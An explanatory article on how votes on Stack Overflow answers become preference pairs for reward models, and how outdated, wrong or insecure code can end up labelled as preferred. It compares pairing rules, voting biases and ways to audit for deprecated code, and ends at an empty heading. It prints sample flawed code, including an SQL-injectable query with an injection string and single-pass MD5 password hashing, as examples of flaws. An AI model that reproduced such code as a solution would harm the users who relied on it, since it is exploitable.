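# Outdated and insecure code in preference data built from votes on programming answers

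## Votes on programming answers and the models trained on them

Stack Overflow is a public question-and-answer website for programmers, opened in 2008. Readers vote on the answers, and since 2021 AI developers have used those votes to train models that predict which of two answers people would prefer. A vote reflects one reader's opinion of an answer at the time. Libraries and security advice later change, and other users may rewrite the answer, but the vote still counts. Some answers with many votes therefore contain code that no longer runs on current software or that an attacker could exploit. Datasets built from the votes still rank these answers as better.

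### How Stack Overflow works

A user posts a question, usually with code that does not work as intended. Anyone may answer, and a popular question collects competing answers for years. Registered users with some reputation (points the site awards for useful contributions) can vote each answer up or down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the site lists the highest-scoring answers first unless the reader chooses another order.

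The person who asked can also mark one answer as "accepted", meaning that it solved the problem. The mark reflects one person's judgement of one case, and askers rarely have a reason to return and move it when a better answer arrives years later.

Readers can comment on an answer, for instance to warn that a function has been removed from a newer version of a library, but comments do not change the answer's score. Anyone can also propose an edit, and experienced users can edit without approval. The site keeps the earlier versions, and the votes stay with the answer when it is edited. If an answer collects 400 upvotes and its author then replaces the code, the answer keeps the 400 upvotes even though they were cast for the old code.

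Stack Overflow, the company that runs the site of the same name, has long published copies of it and of other sites in the Stack Exchange network. Each copy contains the questions, answers, scores, comments and edit histories as they stood on one date. It also gives the date of each vote, but not the voter's name. In *Stack Exchange CC data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014), the company announced that the Internet Archive was hosting the files and pointed readers to the Data Explorer, an online tool for running database queries on a copy that the company refreshed weekly.

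### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same question and a label showing which one people prefer. Developers can pay people to choose between two answers. Using votes is cheaper, because they already rank any two answers with different scores.

A reward model, which some papers call a preference model, learns from many such pairs to give any single answer a number for how much people would prefer it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe the usual construction: take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The link between the numbers and the labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

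P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the number that the model gives to answer A, and sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference r(A) − r(B) into a probability between 0 and 1. If r(A) is 2.0 and r(B) is 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that people prefer A.

Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the labelled winner. In the example, the penalty is 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B. The pair pulls on the two numbers with a strength of one minus that probability, which is 0.18 for a label favouring A and 0.82 for one favouring B, so the label that contradicts what the model has already learned pulls about four and a half times as hard. Over many comparable pairs the pulls balance. If seven labels in ten favour A, the difference between the two numbers settles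 near 0.85, where the formula gives A a probability of 0.7. If most of the labels favour B because most of the voting happened before A became the recommended method, the model learns to prefer B.

The formula has no term for the date of a judgement. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training from human feedback, Lambert lists preference drift "during and after labeling" as one way practice departs from the theory behind reward models.

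In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model scores each one. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, draws N answers from the language model without training it further and outputs the one with the highest score.

### Who has trained on the votes

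The AI company Anthropic began training models on these votes to reduce its need for comparisons made by paid workers, which are expensive. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an extra stage, preference model pre-training, between a model's general language training and its training on a small set of purpose-made comparisons. This stage used 5.8 million pairs from the Stack Exchange snapshots, with labels computed from upvotes and acceptance marks. It also used 1.1 million pairs from the discussion site Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. When only 500 purpose-made pairs followed, the extra stage markedly improved accuracy for models above roughly a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) but did little for smaller ones. The tests covered summaries, common sense and ethics,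 so the gains do not show that the votes taught the models to judge code.

For code, the same team used unit tests instead of votes. Unit tests are small programs that check a function's output against the expected result. The team collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with such tests, had its models write new versions of each function, and used the tests to sort these versions into correct and incorrect.

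A side experiment by Askell and colleagues is relevant to labels that become outdated. They gave 676 symbols an arbitrary ranking, pre-trained models on scrambled versions of it, and then trained them on the original. The more scrambled the early ranking, the more examples the models needed afterwards, and past a certain point they did worse than a model with no preference pre-training. The experiment used symbols rather than programs, but it isolates how having to unlearn a ranking hinders later training.

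In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, released a public set of Stack Exchange preferences, so other developers did not have to process the snapshots themselves. The same year, Meta included about a million Stack Exchange comparisons in the data for the reward models behind its Llama 2 language models. In the largest published use, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs, ordered by score, and used the result in Alibaba's own training pipeline.

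Votes were still used in 2026, but in a smaller role. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained a family of reward models for code in two stages. The first stage used more than 110,000 general preference pairs, of which 12,139 came from the Hugging Face set. The second used more than 350,000 code pairs from other sources, so forum votes supplied under 3 per cent of all the pairs. The largest of those other sources was GitHub, where programmers store and share code. Each GitHub pair contains a file before and after a programmer's change, with the later version labelled as preferred.

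### How far automatic checks have replaced votes for code

Paul and colleagues report that the later training stages of code models now generally avoid reward models and take their training signal from running the code, mainly against tests. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), execution gave the model Qwen2.5-Coder the largest gains of the signals compared, raising its success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, from 88.4 to 91.5 per cent. However, no signal was best in every case, and checks that inspect the code without running it were a strong alternative.

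Developers who train reward models for code tend to construct the pairs themselves. *CodeScaler* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of solutions to predefined programming problems. *RightDiff* (2026) takes its code comparisons from a dataset built by inserting bugs into working programs and pairing each broken version with the correct one.

These methods leave gaps where old votes do harm. Tests need code that runs on its own, and Paul and colleagues point out that code without external dependencies is very rare outside exercises. Code that calls outside libraries is also where deprecated APIs can appear, meaning functions or interfaces that their maintainers advise against using and may remove. Testing whether code works also doesn't show whether it is secure. On the benchmark that Paul and colleagues built, a version of WorldPM with further preference training picked the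 better code in 86 per cent of pairs that differed in correctness, but in only 69 per cent of pairs that differed in security. A 70-billion-parameter Nvidia reward model trained with a different recipe showed a similar gap, scoring 89 and 73 per cent, so forum votes are not the obvious cause.

Preference pairs built from GitHub changes can also be outdated. Paul and colleagues trained only on changes from before March 2019, to keep their training data separate from their test data. The preferred version of a file from 2018 can be as outdated today as a preferred answer from 2018.

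### Terms of access to the snapshots

Contributors to Stack Overflow publish under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, which lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit the author and pass it on under the same licence. According to the unofficial *Stack Exchange data dump*, which runs to 31 March 2026, version 2.5 of the licence covers contributions before 8 April 2011, version 3.0 covers those up to 1 May 2018, and version 4.0 covers everything since.

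Until April 2024 the company released the snapshots through the Internet Archive with no further conditions on AI training. On 12 July 2024 it announced that users would have to log in and download them from a settings page. Users must accept a statement, preserved on the volunteer archivists' page *Stack Exchange* at Archive Team, that the file is for their own use and for "projects that do not include training a large language model". Anyone who passes the file on for such training risks losing access to future downloads. A reward model normally starts out as a large language model, so the condition probably applies to training one on a newly downloaded snapshot.

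According to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, critics dispute the company's right to set such a condition, arguing that CC BY-SA does not allow a distributor to add its own restrictions. The condition includes no claim to cancel the licence, though, and its only stated sanction is the refusal of later downloads.

Stack Overflow prefers AI developers to pay for its data. It markets its questions and answers for model training together with "feedback signals from users and moderators", which presumably include votes. The catalogue entry *Stack Data Licensing* lists more than 83 million questions and answers as of May 2026. Stack Overflow's *Ongoing community data protection* (2024) describes these contracts as subscriptions under which a partner whose access ends must retrain its models without the data. Buyers do not usually publish how they train their models,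 so the small share of votes in open projects such as Themis is a poor guide to their use in commercial models.

Volunteers still republish the snapshots. In the notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump (2025-12-31)* (2026), they warn that the June 2025 snapshot contained bogus entries inserted as watermarks, and say they had found none in the December snapshot when they uploaded it. An auditor therefore needs to know which snapshot a dataset came from.

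### Wrong, outdated and insecure answers

Bad code can reach the winning side of a preference pair in three ways, and each calls for a different check.

Some answers were wrong from the start. This line of Python is meant to turn `www.example.com` into `example.com`:

```python
host = host.lstrip("www.")
```

The line works on some addresses, but `lstrip` removes every leading character that occurs in the string it receives, not the string as a unit, so `www.wikipedia.org` becomes `ikipedia.org`. A reader who tried the line on one address and saw it work may well have voted for it. That vote was already a mistake when it was cast, and testing a better chosen address exposes the fault in any version of Python that runs the line.

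An outdated answer is one that no longer works, or no longer reflects recommended practice, for current versions of the software. The following line adds a row to a table in pandas, a popular Python library for handling data:

```python
df = df.append(new_row, ignore_index=True)
```

The pandas method `DataFrame.append` worked for years, but the maintainers deprecated it in version 1.4, in January 2022, and removed it in version 2.0, in April 2023. Programmers now use `pandas.concat` instead. Someone who upvoted an answer using `DataFrame.append` in 2015 judged it correctly at the time. A test of that answer's code passes with the 2015 version of pandas but fails with the current one, so a checker has to install the current version before running anything.

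Other answers work, then and now, but are insecure. This one looks up a user in a database:

```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

For an ordinary name it returns the right row. If a visitor to the website types `' OR '1'='1` in place of a name, the database treats the text as part of the command and returns every user. Programmers know this security weakness as SQL injection, and it has the number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of flaw. The safe form hands over the name separately from the command:

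```python
cur.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))
```

Readers may vote for the unsafe line because it solved their problem. Ordinary tests pass with either the safe or the unsafe version. To find the flaw, a reviewer has to look for it or use a static analyser, a program that searches code for flaws without running it.

An answer can be both outdated and insecure. For example, many old answers recommend running a password once through MD5, a function that turns text into a short fingerprint, and storing the result. This advice was once common, but attackers can now try billions of guesses a second against such fingerprints. The code still runs, and its output doesn't show the problem.

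## How votes are turned into preference pairs

To build preference pairs from votes, developers need a pairing rule that sets which two answers to compare and what difference in votes counts as a preference. Three published rules treat acceptance and small vote leads differently, and only one accounts for when people posted the answers.

A hypothetical question from 2010 illustrates the rules. It has three answers, and the code in the two older ones no longer runs on the current version of the library.

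| Answer | Posted | Score | Accepted | Code today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 12 | yes | outdated |
| B | 2013 | 1,023 | no | outdated |
| C | 2022 | 31 | no | current |

A programmer looking for working code today should prefer C to either of the others.

### Anthropic's rule

Askell and colleagues first replaced each answer's votes with a coarser number, which can be called its grade:

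grade = log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

If the number of upvotes is negative, the grade is −1. A count of upvotes can't be negative, so "upvotes" here probably means the score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. The team then sampled two answers with different grades and skipped any question that had no such pair.

The formula gives log2(1,024), or 10, for answer B and log2(32), or 5, for answer C, so B is preferred to C. Answer A starts at log2(13), or about 3.7, which rounds to 4, and acceptance raises its grade to 5. A and C then have the same grade and cannot form a pair, even though C has more than twice as many votes.

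The logarithm and the rounding turn small leads into ties. For example, every score from 724 to 1,447 becomes a 10. If the asker accepted neither answer, the preferred one always has more votes. Acceptance can put an answer with fewer votes first, because it counts about as much as doubling the votes. This favours early answers, because askers rarely change which answer they accept.

The rule does not use dates. An answer that collects votes at a steady rate gains about one grade each time its age doubles, whether or not its code still works.

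Askell and colleagues gave each label more influence by splitting every pair into two new comparisons. In one, the winner's text preceded by "GOOD" should beat the same text preceded by "BAD". In the other, the loser's text preceded by "BAD" should beat the same text preceded by "GOOD". After further training on 500 purpose-made pairs, models trained this way were on average about 5 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the original pairs. After 5,000, they were 2 points more accurate. The drawback for outdated code is that the model learns that an answer is good without seeing which answer it beat.

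The team also trained the model to predict the text of the winning answer, because preference training alone transferred poorly to other tasks. The pair of B and C therefore trains the model to write B's outdated code as well as to prefer it.

### Stanford's rule

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), released in 2023, contains 385,000 pairs of comments from Reddit. It includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also posted later. Early comments tend to score higher because more people see them, so an early comment's lead may reflect only its visibility. A later comment that leads has done so despite this disadvantage. A larger successor, SHP-2, extended the approach to Stack Exchange sites, including Stack Overflow.

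The numbered list of conditions in the dataset's documentation contains an error that could mislead anyone rebuilding the dataset from it. It requires the winner to be written "no later than" the loser, when the real rule is that the winner must be written no earlier than the loser. The summary on the same page gives the rule correctly. The data field for how many seconds after the loser the winner appeared is also consistent with the real rule, since it is never negative.

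The reasoning behind the rule can be put as a formula:

votes = readers × share of readers who upvote

If the later answer has had fewer readers and still has more votes, a larger share of its readers must have upvoted it. The rule thus removes the bias from a head start. But it relies on the later answer having had fewer readers, which may stop being true once that answer takes the lead and moves to the top of the page.

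In the example, the rule excludes the pair of B and C because B, the older answer, has more votes. This keeps a misleading label out of the data, which is an advantage over Anthropic's rule. But it also keeps out the correct label, C over B, because a newer answer can be labeled as better than an older one only once it has more votes, and C is 992 votes behind. The more popular the old method was, the less likely the dataset is to contain a pair that favors a better replacement.

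B can still win other pairs, such as "B over A", because it is newer than A and has more votes. The rule compares the two answers' dates with each other, not with today's date, so a winner from 2013 remains a winner however old it gets.

### WorldPM's rule

For WorldPM, Wang and colleagues counted acceptance as one extra upvote, subtracted the downvotes, and sampled two answers with different totals. Acceptance matters far less here than under Anthropic's rule, because it only raises answer A from 12 to 13, well below C's 31. The appendix to *WorldPM* covers vote gaps, topics and answer length, but describes no control for posting date.

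The three rules give these winners for the example:

| Pair | Anthropic | Stanford | WorldPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | B | B |
| A and C | no pair | C | C |
| B and C | B | no pair | B |

No rule produces the label "C over B".

Some developers also use the size of the lead. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, selected Stack Exchange questions where at least one answer had 30 per cent more upvotes than another. They trained their model to score the winner above the loser by a margin equal to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the winner's votes to the loser's. For B and C the ratio is 33 and the margin about 1.5. If B had only twice C's votes, the margin would be 0.3. A lead that B built up over nine extra years would therefore teach the model that B is much better than C. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that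 an answer's position on the page and a "rich get richer" effect can distort upvotes.

### What the WorldPM experiments show

Wang and colleagues chose Stack Exchange after comparing it with two other forums. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum and tested it on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Accuracy was 84.4 per cent with Stack Exchange pairs, 77.0 with Reddit and 69.0 with Quora. Training on Stack Overflow alone gave 83.3 per cent.

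The full training run used each of the 15 million pairs once, with models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On questions with a correct answer, the largest model kept improving with more pairs, while the smallest didn't improve. On tests of subjective preference, no model improved steadily with more pairs.

The votes did help with code. Alibaba trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on its own preference data, one of which started from WorldPM, and used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With the WorldPM version, the language model's score on Alibaba's code benchmark rose from 56.6 to 64.5, the largest gain on any of the company's five in-house benchmarks. An auditor who finds outdated winners in a vote dataset should not therefore assume that its other labels are worthless.

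One might expect a lead of one vote to mean less than a lead of fifty. To check, Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference in score and trained on each group separately:

| Difference in score | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| 3–5 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 76.7 |
| 6–10 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| 11 or more | 85.2 | 71.1 | 74.2 |

The three columns give accuracy in per cent on three reward-model benchmarks. Larger gaps went with better results on RewardBench and worse ones on RM-Bench, while results on two further tests hardly changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap makes no significant difference. SHP's creators disagree, at least for Reddit. They got better results on a cooking forum when they trained only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, but they also limited the number of pairs per question,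 so either change could explain the gain.

Requiring a minimum vote gap between the two answers in a pair could raise the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is outdated, because old answers have had the most time to build large leads.

Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the data by removing every pair in which an existing reward model disagreed with the votes. For Quora this raised RewardBench accuracy from 69.0 to 85.4 per cent, but for Stack Exchange only from 84.4 to 84.9. In a larger test with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs and two different reward models as filters, no combination added more than about one point on RewardBench, though scores on a group of tests with objectively correct answers rose by about two points.

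Wang and colleagues then trained models on the rejected pairs. These models scored between 16 and 20 per cent on RewardBench, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so they had learned roughly the opposite of what the benchmark rewards. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the rejected pairs express genuine preferences, not noise, and they advise against filtering. A simpler explanation is that the filter rejected exactly those pairs that contradicted its own rankings, so a model trained on them would learn to contradict those rankings too. The result therefore doesn't show whether the voters or the filter were right about any particular pair.

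The small gains from filtering don't show that the Stack Exchange labels are up to date, because none of WorldPM's benchmarks tests whether code is current. Its code benchmarks, MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack, consist of short programming problems with correct and incorrect solutions. A filter could have removed thousands of pairs whose preferred answer was outdated without changing the scores.

The benchmarks don't test code for security weaknesses either. Their safety sections cover harmful requests and harmless requests that look harmful. The security result reported earlier, 69 per cent for a further-trained version of WorldPM, comes from the separate benchmark by Paul and colleagues. That benchmark includes 991 security pairs, of which 769 are GitHub changes that fixed a vulnerability. The same model did even worse at recognising faster code (61 per cent) and code that uses less memory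 (64 per cent). This benchmark doesn't measure whether code is current either, and its GitHub changes date from June 2019 to January 2021.

Another result from *WorldPM* suggests how a model could learn to prefer outdated code. Early in training, the model picked the winner in 82 per cent of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57 per cent where the shorter one had. It had first learned that long answers usually win, and needed many more pairs to learn the exceptions. A model could learn to favour old syntax in the same way if most winning answers contain it. Wang and colleagues measured only length and formatting, so their results don't show whether this happens.

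### Exposure

Exposure is the number of readers who saw an answer and so could have voted on it. Suppose 10,000 people a year read an old answer and 1 per cent of them upvote it, while 1,000 people a year read a newer answer and 3 per cent of them upvote it. The old answer gains 100 votes a year and the newer one gains 30. The newer answer falls another 70 votes behind every year, although its readers upvote it three times as often. To gain votes faster than the old answer, it would need more than 3,333 readers a year.

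Once the old answer has been up for ten years and the newer one for five, their scores are 1,000 and 150. Anthropic's rule gives them grades of 10 and 7, so the old answer wins. It also wins under WorldPM's rule, but Stanford's rule produces no pair. Giving older votes less weight (vote decay) would not change the winner, because the old answer also receives more of the recent votes.

Dividing each answer's votes by its number of readers would solve the problem, but the snapshots record views only for each question, so the number of people who scrolled down to a particular answer is unknown. Even a true approval rate would need careful interpretation, because people who read as far as the newer answer may be those for whom the old one has just failed, and they may be unusually grateful for one that works.

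### Position on the page and early votes

A newer answer usually gets fewer readers because it starts near the bottom of the page. Sorting by score keeps an old answer with a large lead near the top, where most readers look and vote.

Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, measured this effect using a change to Stack Overflow. Until August 2009, the site listed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest; after that, it put them in random order. The researchers compared votes cast before and after the change for one of two tied answers on questions without an accepted answer. Their Stack Overflow data contained about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it.

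The older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to get the vote when the site always listed it first than when the order was random. On pages with 15 answers, its chance was about 0.45 when listed first and 0.35 in random order. Random order puts it first half the time, so its chance when listed second must have been about 0.25. Moving it from second to first therefore nearly doubled its chance, with no change to its text or score.

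An answer's age had an effect apart from its position. When the order was random, voters favoured the older of two tied answers on pages with two or three answers, but the newer one on pages with many. The reasoning behind SHP predicts a preference for the newer answer, because it has usually collected the same number of votes in less time. That prediction was wrong for questions with only a few answers, which are the majority.

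Burghardt and colleagues also ran an experiment in which paid workers chose the best answers to questions about English usage. Some workers saw eight answers sorted from highest to lowest by invented scores. Although the scores were random, 68 per cent of the choices fell on the top four answers, compared with the 50 per cent an even spread would give. Once the researchers allowed for position, the displayed score had no measurable effect. Paid workers judging English usage are a poor substitute for programmers choosing code, but their pattern of choices was close to that of real votes on non-technical Stack Exchange sites, especially when there were only two answers.

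The effect of early votes is harder to isolate, because a good answer attracts votes both early and late. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) used a statistical method called instrumental variables. To apply it to early votes, researchers need a factor that changes those votes but affects the answer's final score in no other way. Any resulting change in the final score must then come from the early votes. Researchers can argue that the factor has no other effect on the score, but they can't fully check this against the data.

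Dev and colleagues used records from Stack Exchange sites and found that ordinary regression overstates the influence of the first votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understates the effect of an answer's initial position by a factor of up to 1.9, and the effect of the answerer's gold badges, which the site awards for achievements, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. The size of each effect varied between sites.

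Both studies suggest that an old answer benefits more from its place at the top of the page than from readers copying earlier voters. Early votes still matter because they determine which answer gets that place. Stanford's rule corrects for older answers' head start but not for the influence of authors' badges. A later answer can therefore overtake an earlier one, and become the preferred answer in the dataset, partly because its author is well known.

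### Votes for an earlier version of the text

An answer keeps its votes when its text changes. Preference pairs contain the latest text, which may differ from what most voters read.

Sometimes the label is still right, but only by luck. Suppose an answer received 300 of its 320 votes while it contained a database query open to SQL injection, and an editor then replaced the query with a safe one. A pair in which this answer wins teaches the model to prefer safe code, although 300 people voted for the unsafe version. In other cases the label is wrong. An answer may have a score of only 5 because its code was faulty for years, and even after its author corrects the code, the answer loses to a rival with 50 votes and worse code. An edit can also introduce a fault into an answer that had earned its votes.

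None of the three pairing rules accounts for which version of an answer each vote was cast on. SHP-2 leaves out Stack Exchange questions edited after the answers appeared, but it does not exclude edited answers.

Edits also make the posting date a poor guide to the age of the code. An answer from 2012 may have been updated last month, while one from 2020 has never been edited. If the 2020 answer has more votes, Stanford's rule treats it as the later answer and labels it as preferred, even though its text is older.

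The vote dates in the snapshots are enough to estimate the size of the problem. Burghardt and colleagues used them to work out each answer's score just before a given vote. An auditor can use them to count the votes an answer received before its last substantial edit, but would need the edit history to recover what those voters read.

### GitHub stars

Developers who collect code from GitHub face a similar problem with stars, which users give to repositories (projects) they like or want to find again. Some developers have selected training code by star count. In 2023 the team behind SantaCoder, an open code model with 1.1 billion parameters, found that training only on files from repositories with at least five stars made the model worse at coding benchmarks. Researchers later identified millions of suspected fake stars on GitHub, many of them used to promote malware, so a high count may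 not even reflect real users' opinions. Paul and colleagues still required at least 15 stars when selecting reputable repositories for their benchmark, but they also required at least five contributors and ten GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). A star also applies to a whole repository and remains when the code changes, so it is weak evidence that a particular file is current or secure.

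## Finding answers that are out of date

None of the three pairing rules checks whether an answer's code still works, so anyone who builds or audits a dataset has to look for outdated winning answers separately. They can use what users have written about an answer, or software maintainers' records of the functions they have replaced or removed. User remarks are easy to search but cover few of the cases. Maintainers' records cover more if the auditor can work out which library function a piece of code calls.

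### Searching the comments

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched for comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They skipped a thread if the same word appeared in the question or any of its answers, because the whole discussion might be about old technology. In a snapshot from August 2017, the search found 52,177 answers, about 0.2 per cent of the 23 million on the site.

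Two of the researchers then read a random sample of 669 of these answers and checked them against the software's documentation. About 75 per cent were obsolete. The false alarms included a comment that a function's result would be obsolete as soon as it arrived, and a guess that PHP might one day deprecate something. The two researchers drew more answers until they had 669 obsolete ones, and each labelled the full set independently before they resolved their disagreements.

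Changes to third-party libraries explained 31.7 per cent of the cases, changes to the programming language 30.9 per cent, dead or outdated references 15.5 per cent and outdated tools 12.9 per cent. An answer could be outdated for more than one reason.

In 58.4 per cent of the cases, the comment appeared within 24 hours of the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the obsolete answers were probably obsolete when posted. If so, filtering out old answers would not solve the problem, since a new answer can contain old code. But the figure comes from all 52,177 answers, including the quarter that were false alarms. Depending on how many of those fell in the first day, the true share could be between about 45 and 78 per cent. The figure also covers only answers that drew a comment. The asker and rival answerers read a new answer closely, while an answer that becomes outdated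 in its sixth year is flagged only if a later reader comments on it.

After the comment, their writers or other users updated only 20.5 per cent of the 669 answers, and in 6.3 per cent of cases someone posted a new answer to deal with the problem. These reactions took 118 days on average. Zhang and colleagues found no asker who moved the acceptance mark to another answer, although 44 per cent of the answers in the full set were accepted.

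The tags (topic labels on questions) with the highest share of such answers were node.js at 0.36 per cent, ajax at 0.34, and android and objective-c at 0.32 each. This ranking is plausible because these are fast-moving web and mobile technologies. The size of a tag made no difference to its share. Because the shares are based on complaints, an auditor can use them to decide where to look first, but not to estimate how many answers are outdated.

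### Code copied from open-source projects

Researchers can find some outdated code by tracing it to its source. Ragkhitwetsagul, Krinke and colleagues (2018), in *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow*, compared 72,365 Java snippets from accepted answers with the code of 111 open-source projects. Two programs that detect copied code found 2,289 possible matches, which the researchers classified by hand. For 153 snippets, they found evidence, such as a note in the answer, that the author had copied from a particular project. For 100 of these, the project had since changed or deleted the code.

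That is a broad test of whether an answer is outdated. In 64 of the 100 cases the developers had added or improved a feature, and in 9 they had only tidied the code or its style. Deprecation explained 15 cases and bug fixes 10, so only about a quarter give a clear reason to prefer a different answer. One of these is a function for displaying file sizes, copied from the data-processing system Hadoop into an answer in 2009. Hadoop's developers rewrote it in 2013 because it could go wrong when several parts of a program used it at once, but the answer kept the old version.

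The researchers returned to the 100 answers in May 2018, about two years after their snapshot. Ninety-nine were still accepted. Thirty-four of the questions had newer answers, but only five had an answer with more votes than the outdated one. For the other 95 questions, a dataset that ranks answers by score would contain no pair in which another answer is preferred to the outdated one.

Only six of the 100 had comments warning of a problem. The paper quotes four of these comments, and none contains any of the words that Zhang and colleagues searched for. One is just "spring 3.1 stuff". Zhou and Walker (2016) found a similar pattern for Android code in *API Deprecation*. Their sample of accepted answers contained 86 uses of deprecated functions. A commenter pointed out one of these uses, and two more were acknowledged in the answers themselves.

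Many readers who have problems with code from the site don't report them. Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues surveyed 87 people who had reused code from the site, most of them recruited through Facebook and a Thai technology forum. Fifty-seven had had problems with the code, and 36 of those had never reported one. An auditor who removes only answers commenters complained about will therefore leave most of the outdated ones in place.

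### Broken links and replaced standards

Links are easier to test than code. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Broken External Links on Stack Overflow*, requested every outside link in the site's posts and comments from a server in Virginia, then retried the failures from Singapore. Both attempts failed for 14.2 per cent of all links and 11.0 per cent of those in answers. Older links failed more often, with the failure rate reaching 22.9 per cent for those posted in August 2008.

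The share of broken links varied little with an answer's score, staying between 11.1 and 13.6 per cent. Comments mentioned the problem in only 1.6 per cent of the posts that had a broken link, and users had removed just 5.8 per cent of the broken links.

These figures somewhat overstate how many pages have disappeared. In 13 per cent of the failures the server refused access, and in nearly 3 per cent it rejected the type of request, which asked only for the page's header. Some of those pages might have opened in a browser. A dead link is also weak evidence about the code beside it. In a sample of answers with broken links, 70 per cent of the links led to supporting information and 22 per cent to working examples. A broken link is therefore a reason to examine an answer, but not enough to call it outdated unless the answer contains little besides the link.

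Zhang and colleagues also tried a more direct check, using the RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet protocols. The official list records which RFCs have replaced which. Of the 21,591 answers that mentioned an RFC, 10,793 cited one that a newer document had replaced, and users had updated only 611 of these. A new RFC often keeps most of the old rules, so many of the remaining answers may still give correct advice. But the check found thousands of possibly outdated answers without relying on comments. Records of deprecated functions allow the same kind of check for code.

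### Which outdated answers users encounter

In March 2021 Stack Overflow added questions about outdated answers to its monthly satisfaction survey, and 963 randomly selected users replied. The company combined their answers into a weighted average for each kind of outdated answer, where a higher number means that users see it more often:

| Kind of answer | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| Still works, but a newer and better way exists | 0.46 |
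| No longer works because the language or framework changed | 0.34 |
| Useful only for older technologies | 0.33 |
| Code is generally broken | 0.21 |
| Now poses a security risk | 0.16 |

The company didn't publish the weights, so the numbers are useful mainly as a ranking. The low figure for security is weak evidence that such answers are rare, since insecure code often appears to work. The problem in the top row is hard to detect automatically, because a better method can appear without anyone deprecating the old one.

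Users also rated the importance of the signs they use to recognise an outdated answer. They rated comments and a notice on the answer highest, at 0.31 each, and the total of upvotes and downvotes lowest, at 0.20.

### How a library retires a function

Maintainers usually announce that they advise against a function, keep it working for a while, and then remove it. The announcement may appear in the release notes, in the documentation or in the code itself. A Python library can mark a function like this:

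```python
def old_mean(values):
    warnings.warn("use mean() instead", DeprecationWarning)
    return mean(values)
```

A deprecated function still returns the right result, so an ordinary test passes. Python hides many deprecation warnings by default, so a checker should switch them on before running an answer's code.

He and Xiao (2026), in *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries*, traced 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods in 33 libraries. For each one they recorded three releases: the one that announced the deprecation, the one that removed the original definition from the source code, and the first in which a previously working call failed. In 68.6 per cent of cases the old call still worked after the announcement. In the rest it had stopped working by the release that announced the deprecation, so users had no time to adapt.

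Calls to an old function don't always stop working when its definition is removed. In 147 cases the maintainers removed the definition first, usually keeping the old name as an alias for the new function. The web framework Tornado, for instance, made `get_secure_cookie` another name for `get_signed_cookie`. In 43 cases the call failed while the definition was still in the source code. An auditor should therefore run the old call on the current version instead of searching the library's files for its name.

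To check answers in bulk, an auditor needs a table that lists each deprecated function, its replacement, the release that announced the change and the release in which the old call failed. Building it requires reading through release notes, because many have no section dedicated to deprecations. He and Xiao found such a section in the notes for only 38 of the 165 releases they sampled, so they also searched the rest of the text for words such as "instead" and "renamed". *APIScanner* (2021) cites earlier research in which nearly a third of deprecated Python functions were missing from the official documentation, and proposes extracting the list from a library's source code.

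Some functions have no replacement to list. Lamothe and Shang (2018) could not find one for 26 per cent of the deleted or deprecated Android methods they examined. In 26 Java libraries, Zhou and Walker found that only 55 per cent of deprecation messages named a specific replacement. The libraries also removed many functions without first deprecating them, and 12 of the 26 later withdrew some of their deprecations. An auditor should therefore date the table and rebuild it before each use.

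When a function or method has a replacement, changing the name may not be enough. He and Xiao found that the parameters (the inputs a function accepts) differed for 41 per cent of replaced functions and 29 per cent of replaced methods. Some of these differences are harmless, for example when a new parameter has a default value. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) also looks at changes in return types, classes and packages.

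### Working out which function a fragment calls

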